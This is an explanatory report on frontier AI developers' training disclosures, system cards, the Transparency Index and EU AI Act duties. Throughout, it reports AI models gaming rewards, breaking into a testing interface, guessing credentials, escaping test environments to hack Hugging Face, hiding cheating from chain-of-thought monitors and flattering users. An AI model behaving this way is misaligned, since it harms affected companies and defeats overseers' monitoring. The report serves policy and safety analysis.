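# What frontier AI developers disclose about training, and how governments are alerted to serious safety problems

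## What developers know about their models and whom they could tell

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and software, interpret images and, when they run as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train them, partly because of the cost. Building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. These developers hold nearly all the evidence on how their models came to behave as they do. Everyone else depends on what the developers choose to publish and what a few recent laws require them to hand over.

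### The making of a model

Development runs roughly from data collection to release, though the stages overlap and developers often go back a step. Along the way, developers gather information that outsiders cannot get by examining the finished product.

Developers collect training data with crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically), obtain private collections from other companies, reuse conversations with their own users and have earlier models write synthetic examples. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, lists all of these sources for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI gave the quantity of text as more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the form's top band. It named one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and wrote that the private data spans "a diverse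 set of domains and contexts". OpenAI's engineers can look up what those datasets contain, in what proportions they mixed them and what their filters removed. An outsider could not tell from the form whether the model had been trained on, say, laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses.

In pretraining, the developer runs this data through a neural network, a very large web of numerical connections. The network repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) to reduce the errors. This takes an enormous amount of computation. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* relays the company's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A chip count is a poor guide to total computation, because the total also depends on how long and how hard the chips ran. The developer knows the total and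 how the model's abilities grew during the run.

A newly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To change that, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. People write some of these examples (OpenAI worked with experienced professionals on examples of office work), and older models generate others. Developers keep the examples private, along with the instructions for the people who write or rate them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite those instructions as a possible hidden cause of later problems, because a badly worded instruction can bias every rating based on it.

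In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to reason. The model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts, and training strengthens the ways of reasoning that lead to good scores. Developers can read these chains of thought, but users and outside investigators often cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training, which is all training after pretraining, and to extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. More of a model's capability therefore now comes from a stage of training that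 leaves few public traces.

A harmless case illustrates how much the reward signals matter. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. Users noticed, but only OpenAI could explain the increase, which it did in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Staff compared outputs from reinforcement learning and found that the reward for nerdiness favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The pattern also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many examples mentioning such creatures in a later model's fine-tuning data.

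Safety training uses the same techniques to make a model refuse dangerous requests, stay within its permissions and report honestly on its own work. It can take place at different stages of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work on alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) at every point from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

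Outsiders may be unable to see a developer's training mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses an error that Anthropic itself reported. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the scoring software could read about 8% of the model's chains of thought. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers rely on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and a model that scores better when its reasoning looks innocent may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning. Redwood guessed that a few hours' work would have revealed the fault in the Opus and Sonnet models, but no customer was in a position to do that work.

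Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and publishes some of the results. To interpret them, readers need to know whether the tests resembled the training, since a good score on familiar problems is weak evidence. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which tests its staff had built after training ended. One of these put models in front of an access barrier. The older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in 19%. The improvement is stronger evidence because OpenAI could not have trained Astra on that test. But models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which weakens the evidence slightly, since good conduct in a test may not carry over.

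Employees meanwhile use the new model in their work, often as a coding agent with access to the company's own systems. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it this way, then restricted its use for an initial period, with monitors that page a human who can stop the work. The logs from these weeks record how a model behaves on real tasks while the public may not know that it exists. Some models are only ever used internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was carried out mainly by agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

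When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, or model card, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Cards are long, but little of their text is about training. The Astra card has two short paragraphs on data and training. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the entries on training data and process, crowd workers and usage policy all start on the same page. The developer also gains new private knowledge after release, because it can compare failures across many users, each of whom may assume that the failure they saw was isolated.

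Developers' records can contain evidence of problems that the developers won't notice until they look. Anthropic's scoring error went unnoticed through several models, and OpenAI recognised some of the warning signs in its training runs only when it reviewed the runs after the break-in.

### Standing disclosure and notice of an event

Standing disclosure is information about how a developer made and tested a model. Developers usually provide it at release, and it covers the model as a whole. System cards and the EU data summary are examples. Notice of an event is an urgent message that something has gone wrong, and it concerns one occurrence. The first version will often be incomplete because the developer has to send it before its staff understand the cause.

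California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires both public disclosure and reports to the government. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, large developers must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, a report on its capabilities and risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

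A developer can disclose a lot about how it trains its models without disclosing the serious safety problems it finds in them. In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly before it has caused concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to make it public if there was no data breach and no effect on investors or consumers.

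### Who could receive the information

The public is the natural audience for findings that help people judge a model and give attackers nothing they can use immediately. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. For an attack on a cipher that banks rely on today, a security agency would be a better first recipient, because it could help arrange repairs before criminals learn of the weakness.

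A regulator can receive trade secrets. To check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, officials may need to know the exact rewards it used in training, which rivals would also want to know.

The harmed party needs specific details quickly. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had to know which credentials the agents had taken so that it could cancel them. Publishing a list of working credentials would have invited a second break-in. Sometimes the harmed parties are private individuals. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. Listed companies must also notify their investors of a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material.

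Other developers run similar tests, so a fault at one company may well exist at others. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A precise account of how an agent escaped from its test environment would help other developers fix the same fault. It would also help attackers, which is a reason for developers to share it with each other before anyone publishes it.

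An auditor, an outside specialist who assesses the evidence, may need the raw logs. These can contain users' prompts and personal data, so the auditor usually gets access to them while the public sees only the findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the models' behaviour in the July incident and published their own report.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agent traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents then did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted log in the incident report and have the developer keep the complete one for investigators who ask. Whether a complete log should be published depends largely on whose data it contains. The agents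 in the July case were working on OpenAI's own tests, so there was little customer privacy to protect, which supports Delangue's argument. But the traces also recorded working methods of attack and private data from Hugging Face, and someone would have had to remove both before publication.

### Why an incident report needs the training history

Suppose an official receives a report that an AI agent left its test environment and entered another company's servers. The initial report could look the same whether the cause was a flaw in the software around the model or training that rewarded this sort of behaviour. If it was a software flaw, a patch may be enough. If it was training, a patch would close one route, but the model would still tend to behave this way in other settings, and other models from the same training programme might too.

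OpenAI's own investigation found both kinds of cause. The agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in the software that served their test environment. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating increased as the run went on. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software package broke into the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced such behaviour and that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later. It published these findings on August 26, five weeks after acknowledging its part in the break-in.

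By the time OpenAI traced the goblins to their reward signal, it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, and the creatures came back in that model. An official who asked only about the model in the complaint would have missed the one in which the fault was about to reappear. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs for every version, recording the data, feedback and learning methods that went into each update, which could help officials trace such faults. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies also preserve organisational records, such as who approved a change and how staff were meant to escalate a concern, because the cause may lie in a decision rather than in the model.

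Even a full training history may not reveal why a model misbehaves. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its model GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI had all the records but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. A government official with the same records would probably have done no better, but would at least have known which changes to suspect.

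Incidents can also change what developers routinely disclose. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives models a very hard hacking task and plants an easier, forbidden target beside it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra attacked it in none. OpenAI published both results in Astra's system card and cautioned that two planted targets are limited evidence about anything else. A reader who had never heard of the incident would have had little reason to look for that test in a system card, or to notice its absence from another developer's.

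Two questions follow. What do developers disclose now, to whom and how soon? And how much of it should be compulsory?

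## What developers publish about training

Developers of the most capable models used to describe their training in research papers. Today they publish long documents on how a model behaves, but only about one page on how they made it. Some open-weight developers (companies that let anyone download a model's weights) still explain their methods. Developers of closed models have recently begun to report certain training errors. These errors can matter more for safety than the facts the developers withhold.

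### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in enough detail for a well-funded rival to attempt a copy. They gave the model's architecture, size (175 billion weights), learning rates and number of training tokens (300 billion). They also gave the data mixture: roughly 60% from a filtered version of Common Crawl, 22% from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. However, they called the book collections "Books1" and "Books2" and did not identify the books.

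The same paper contains an early admission of a training error. OpenAI had meant to remove training text that overlapped with the tests it would later give the model, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore built versions of the tests without the overlapping material and compared the scores, so that readers could judge how much the overlap had helped. In 2022, Meta disclosed more about OPT-175B, a model the same size as OpenAI's, by publishing its engineers' logbook. Hardware failures had forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times.

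OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this practice. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It disclosed little more than that GPT-4 predicted the next token, that its data came from public and licensed sources, and that OpenAI had fine-tuned it with human feedback. OpenAI did explain one part of the safety training, in which copies of GPT-4 checked answers against a written rubric, with criteria such as whether an answer refused a harmful request in the right way. Their verdicts became an extra reward. OpenAI also published a system card on the model's dangers with the report. Since then, developers of closed models have mostly published a lot about how their models behave and little about how they are made.

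### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of the change is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other US universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. Of the indicators, 34 cover how the model is made (data, labour, computing power and methods), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. All indicators count equally, so a company gets one point for naming the supplier of its computing power and one for disclosing how much of it the final training run used, although the second is far more informative.

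To earn a point, a company has to publish something specific. In earlier editions, a vague description of a model's capabilities was enough, but Wan and colleagues now ask which capabilities the company deliberately trained for after pretraining. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 89.4%, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores or publish more, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company that lacked a figure could still earn the point by naming the supplier that had it, so a point doesn't always mean that the public learned the figure.

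Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) drew on two kinds of report. The researchers approached 23 companies, and seven (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) submitted their own. For another six, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score. One company that declined told the researchers its team was too busy. The share of companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year, a sign of declining openness that doesn't depend on how the indicators were worded.

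The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta landed in the middle, with scores between 31 and 46. Their scores on training were much worse than their totals:

| Company and model | Sources of data | Properties of data | Computing power |
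|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

"Properties of data" covers the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero in this category. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation the final training run took and what their models cost, which was about $10 million for an IBM model with 8 billion weights and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's. Leading systems cost far more, so the two most open companies were building much smaller models.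 Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, had used the most computing power. IBM and Writer also sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may require information that ordinary chatbot users never ask for.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40, which Stanford announced under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, overstates the change. The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged ones, and several of the revised ones are stricter. The companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and about 49 in 2025, and the harder indicators may explain part of that drop of around six points.

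Some individual cases are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) and energy use in 2024, but neither in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points even though it prepared its own report in both years. Mistral's fell 37 points, but it submitted a report only in 2024, so some of the drop may reflect information that the company has but the researchers couldn't find.

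The December 2025 edition is still the latest on Stanford CRFM's page for the index, so its scores describe models that their developers have since replaced several times.

### What recent system cards contain

Newer cards are longer but don't add much about data or computing power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, but its section on training data and process fits on one page. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as sources. It says that it removed duplicates and classified documents, but not what the classifiers screened out. The section covers everything after pretraining in one sentence about "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of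 how the model should behave.

The deeplearning.ai article *Behold Mythos!* listed Claude Fable 5's number of weights, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic released the model's successor, Fable 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card and dismissed the training section in one line because it did not differ meaningfully from earlier versions.

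OpenAI's descriptions are just as standardised. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists the sources of GPT-5.2's data in one sentence, which begins by likening the model to OpenAI's others. The sources are the public internet, third-party partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The Astra card has two short paragraphs on data and training, compared with 27 pages on monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, for example by reading the chain of thought. The newest card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), again has a separate section on data and training.

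Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) has a fuller list of data sources, including licensed data and data from users of Google's products. Google also disclosed that it used reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving problems. It named the type of chip it used but did not disclose the amount of computation.

DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, disclosed much more about its method in its report on DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The report includes the formula for its reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0, the correct answer gets a value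 of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek also described its graders. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade these tasks, because the model being trained might learn to fool it.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) |
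|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Crawled pages, private datasets, user conversations, synthetic data (from its EU form) | Crawled pages, public and private datasets, synthetic data | Crawled pages, licensed data, user data, synthetic data | An existing base model, plus about 800,000 fine-tuning examples, described by type |
| Computing power | More than 100,000 GPUs, announced at launch | No figure in the training section | Type of chip only | About 2.8 million GPU-hours for the base model, from a separate report |
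| Reinforcement learning method | General description | Discussed mainly through its faults | Kinds of problem named | Full algorithm |
| Reward design | Mentioned as part of alignment work | Some faulty tasks described | Not described | Rules for reasoning tasks, reward models for general ones |
| Safety training | Separate section on training in values | Training towards the constitution | Safety filtering of data | Rewards for helpful and harmless answers |
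| Known training errors | Rewarded cheating, in a separate incident report | Tasks that rewarded guessing credentials | None reported | Failed approaches, and an earlier version that mixed languages |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because an empty cell can mean that training went smoothly, that nobody checked, or that the company found something and kept it private. A developer that looks hard for errors and publishes them will appear worse in this row than one that does neither.

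DeepSeek's example also shows that a model's overall score on the index can be a poor guide to how much its developer disclosed about what training rewarded. R1 scored 32, below OpenAI's o3, because DeepSeek disclosed almost nothing about where its data came from or how people used the model. But outside researchers could learn far more about what R1's training had rewarded than about what o3's had.

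### Training facts that bear on safety

Many of the facts in the index matter for other reasons. Data sources matter to authors whose work a developer has copied, and water use matters to people who live near a data centre. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with access to a company's computers needs different information.

The most valuable single fact for developers to disclose is probably whether training scored the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed why in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for instance by making a program quit before it could fail the tests. It often wrote down its plan first. A second model that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the instances of two common cheats, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.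 When the researchers penalised chains of thought that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it.

A clean chain of thought is therefore good evidence only if training put little pressure on it to look clean. Readers can check this for R1 in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward on the final answer alone, but its harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well. It also rewarded reasoning in a single language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Training may have taught R1 to leave harmful plans out of its reasoning, so anyone monitoring the reasoning for them could miss them. None of the index's 100 indicators directly covers training pressure on the chain of thought. The closest ones cover whether a developer has described its training objectives and whether users can see the intermediate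 text.

Tests of finished models can partly make up for missing information about training. Anthropic measured how well Mythos 5.1 could control what it wrote in its reasoning, and found it more reliable at this than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Outsiders can't tell from the test whether some feature of the training produced this ability or whether it came with greater general capability. If training was the cause, this ability could be stronger in the next model unless Anthropic changes something.

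Developers also publish little about how closely their tests resembled the training. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its capability tests, though OpenAI had at least tried to measure this overlap for GPT-3. For safety tests, Anthropic now says that, except where its card marks otherwise, none of its alignment tests used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training. This is useful, but readers have to take it on trust, and a test can still share a theme with the training.

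Rewards can also encourage behaviour that the developer did not intend. A reward that happens to favour answers about goblins matters little, but one that favours getting past a login page could matter a great deal once the model works as an agent on other people's systems. The total computing power used in training, by contrast, gives a rough idea of how capable a model may be but almost no information about how it will behave.

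### Training errors that developers have disclosed

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card discloses errors in training in its alignment assessment, as part of a review of the training data. The card's section on training, some 80 pages earlier, doesn't mention them. Some practice tasks in which the model operated a computer had inadvertently rewarded it for guessing credentials. Related cheating then appeared in computer-use tasks that Anthropic had held back from training, so the model had learned something broader than a trick for a few faulty tasks. Anthropic audited every task of this type and removed the affected ones from future training runs, but the model it released had already learned from them.

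Anthropic also searched the training records for verbalised grader awareness, its term for cases where the model remarks that something is grading it. These remarks were more common in programming tasks than in tasks designed to train good values. Their frequency helps readers decide how much weight to give the test results, because a model that has learned to work for the grader may behave differently when it believes nobody is scoring it. Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in training tasks about as rarely as any recent Claude model, or more rarely.

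Anthropic had disclosed training errors before. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), it reported that early versions were too willing to obey harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy the model, partly because staff had accidentally left out a set of fine-tuning examples meant to prevent this. An early version also seemed to have learned from transcripts in Anthropic's published research on deceptive models, and it sometimes responded as if it were in one of the fictional scenarios they contained. Anthropic found both problems before release and trained the model further to reduce them.

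The scoring error that exposed some of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the grader was more serious in one respect, because customers were already using two of the affected models before anyone knew that their chains of thought were less reliable evidence than Anthropic had believed. OpenAI found even later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, that a training run had rewarded breaking into a testing interface.

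These disclosures show that developers can describe a serious training fault without revealing much of commercial value. Without publishing its full set of tasks or its reward code, Anthropic was able to explain that some computer-use tasks rewarded guessing passwords. Outside evaluators can use that information to decide what to test for, while rivals gain little from it beyond a reason to check their own tasks.

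What developers publish is also selective, and outsiders can't tell how much is left out. As an unusual check on the completeness of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of the company's internal Slack channels and asked it to review the alignment assessment. This could catch an omission that staff had discussed in those channels. It is much weaker than an inspection by an outside inspector whom Anthropic didn't choose, and it can't reveal an error that nobody at the company has noticed.

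Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators, not its own tests, had caught several recent problems, including a case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. The outside partner investigated and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same exploit. The partner could establish this from the models' behaviour, but it would have needed Anthropic's records to find out whether a shared feature of their training was responsible.

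### What research papers add

A system card describes one finished model, so it can rarely show which part of the training produced a given behaviour. To find that out, a developer has to train several versions that differ in one respect and compare them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared different kinds of alignment training in this way.

The researchers trained one version to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself into fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is a rather different task from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories in which AI systems behave well. When the researchers trained a model on cases that closely resembled the test, its score on that test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits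 did not.

That last result suggests that system cards would be more useful if they included a sentence or two on what the safety training contained and how it differed from the test. This would reveal much less to competitors than disclosing the data mixture or the reward code.

Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on older Claude models. Their paper provides evidence about which methods work, and other developers can try those methods, but it does not document how Anthropic trained Fable 5.2. A method that carried over well in an older model may need testing again in a more capable one.

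## What the law requires developers to disclose about training

No EU or US law requires developers to tell the public how they trained a model, beyond a summary of the training data. The EU comes closest to requiring a full account, but most of it goes to regulators, who often have to ask for it and must keep it confidential. US state laws on frontier models require developers to disclose their safety plans but very little about training. The US federal government also required reports on the largest training runs for a little over a year, until President Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025.

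### The technical file for EU regulators

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, these companies' main duties are to keep a technical file on the model, inform businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the current wording.

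Most of the Act's requirements about training concern the technical file. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page reproduces the file's minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The developer must also record where the data came from, how it filtered the data, how many data points it used, how much computation and time the training took, and how much energy the model consumed.

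The Act requires more if a model poses "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must add a detailed account of their evaluations and, where applicable, of adversarial testing and changes to the model, including alignment and fine-tuning. Developers of free and open-source models don't need to keep the file unless the model poses systemic risk.

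For safety, the most promising item is what the model is designed to optimise for, because an honest answer about reinforcement learning would describe the rewards. But the answer can be short. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for the technical file that recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key choices. Its sample answer describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences. A developer could follow that sample without mentioning that some of the model's practice tasks had rewarded guessing passwords.

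The form also specifies who may see each item. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can get the amount of training computation to two significant figures. National authorities can get only the order of magnitude, and businesses that build on the model get neither figure. For example, a company that builds recruitment software on a model would learn what types of data the developer used and roughly how the developer cleaned the data, but would not get a description of the training process.

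Regulators receive their part of the file only if the AI Office asks for it, and officials have little reason to ask unless they see a sign that something went wrong in training. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items officials strictly need at the time. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. Developers must keep old versions of the file for ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could later check what a developer had recorded before an incident.

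### The public summary of training content

The public summary covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. It is a form with mandatory questions, and the detail required depends on where the data came from. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a developer to name large public datasets. For web pages it collected itself, the developer must describe its crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. It can describe private datasets in general terms unless their use is already public, and can say even less about data it licensed from rights holders.

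On the form, developers report the total amount of each type of data only as one of three very broad bands. The highest band for text is more than 10 trillion tokens. Developers do not have to report the proportions of different sources. The Commission deliberately left "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models" confidential.

These choices suit the summary's main purpose, which is to help people exercise legal rights such as copyright and data protection. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to study risks, but they can't learn from a summary of data what behaviour the training rewarded. One question does concern how a model was made, since a developer that trained on text from another company's model must name that model if it was already on the market.

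According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. If a developer trains a released model on further data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Fines for failing to publish can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

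Compliance was poor when enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab reported finding 39 summaries and said it believed another 20 were missing. Using its own method, the lab gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Some of the omissions are easy to check. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, even though the form calls for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl but did not give the version, so readers could not tell which pages it contained.

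The lab also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be lawful if Sol was built on Luna without significant changes to the data, but an outsider can't tell. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It later counted 80 summaries on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, so publication has become more common, or the lab has become better at finding them.

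Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare rules of this kind to nutrition labels in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* and argue that the rules' designers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The missing website lists also suggest a simpler problem, since even a well-designed question achieves little if companies can leave it blank.

### The Model Report

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of the voluntary code, applies only to systemic-risk models. Developers who sign up to it also commit to sending the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time the model reaches the market. They send the report without a request, unlike the technical file, and can't redact it except where national security law requires them to.

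The report must contain a high-level description of how the company developed the model, including the training method and data, and how these differ from those of its other models. This comparison could be valuable because a new reward or a new kind of practice task is a natural place to look for new behaviour. Most of the report is about risk. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must supply its evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes the techniques it plans to use over the next six months to develop the model further.

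Some of the code's requirements come close to covering the training errors that developers have disclosed voluntarily. A developer must describe the limitations of its safety measures, and the code gives the example of training on bad behaviour in a way that makes later bad behaviour harder to spot. The developer must also report changes that affect how well those measures work, such as the chain of thought becoming harder for humans to read. If a grader had scored some of a model's reasoning during training, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, these clauses would give the developer a good reason to disclose it. But the code does not explicitly require developers to say whether the chain of thought was scored in training.

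If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification for releasing the model but can leave out the description of the training method. Developers must update the report if something undermines their justification, including a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

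The public sees much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risks, but models that qualify as similarly safe to an existing model, or safer, are exempt. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their legal duties, which need not produce a report in this format.

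### What the AI Office can now demand

Until August 2026, these duties were binding but the Commission could not enforce them. It can now demand a developer's documentation and, under *Article 91* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. This covers much more than the technical file. Officials could plausibly need a developer's reward code or the logs of a training run to judge whether it had properly assessed a systemic risk. A request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

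Under rules that took effect on 10 August, the Commission can also demand a model's weights, its source code and any level of access that the developer's own staff have (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators test. Outside experts who work for the Commission must promise to protect trade secrets. Access to weights would help officials measure what a model does, but they would still need the training records to learn which rewards shaped it.

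The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use formal powers if they fail. These include restricting a model or requiring the developer to withdraw it from the market. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

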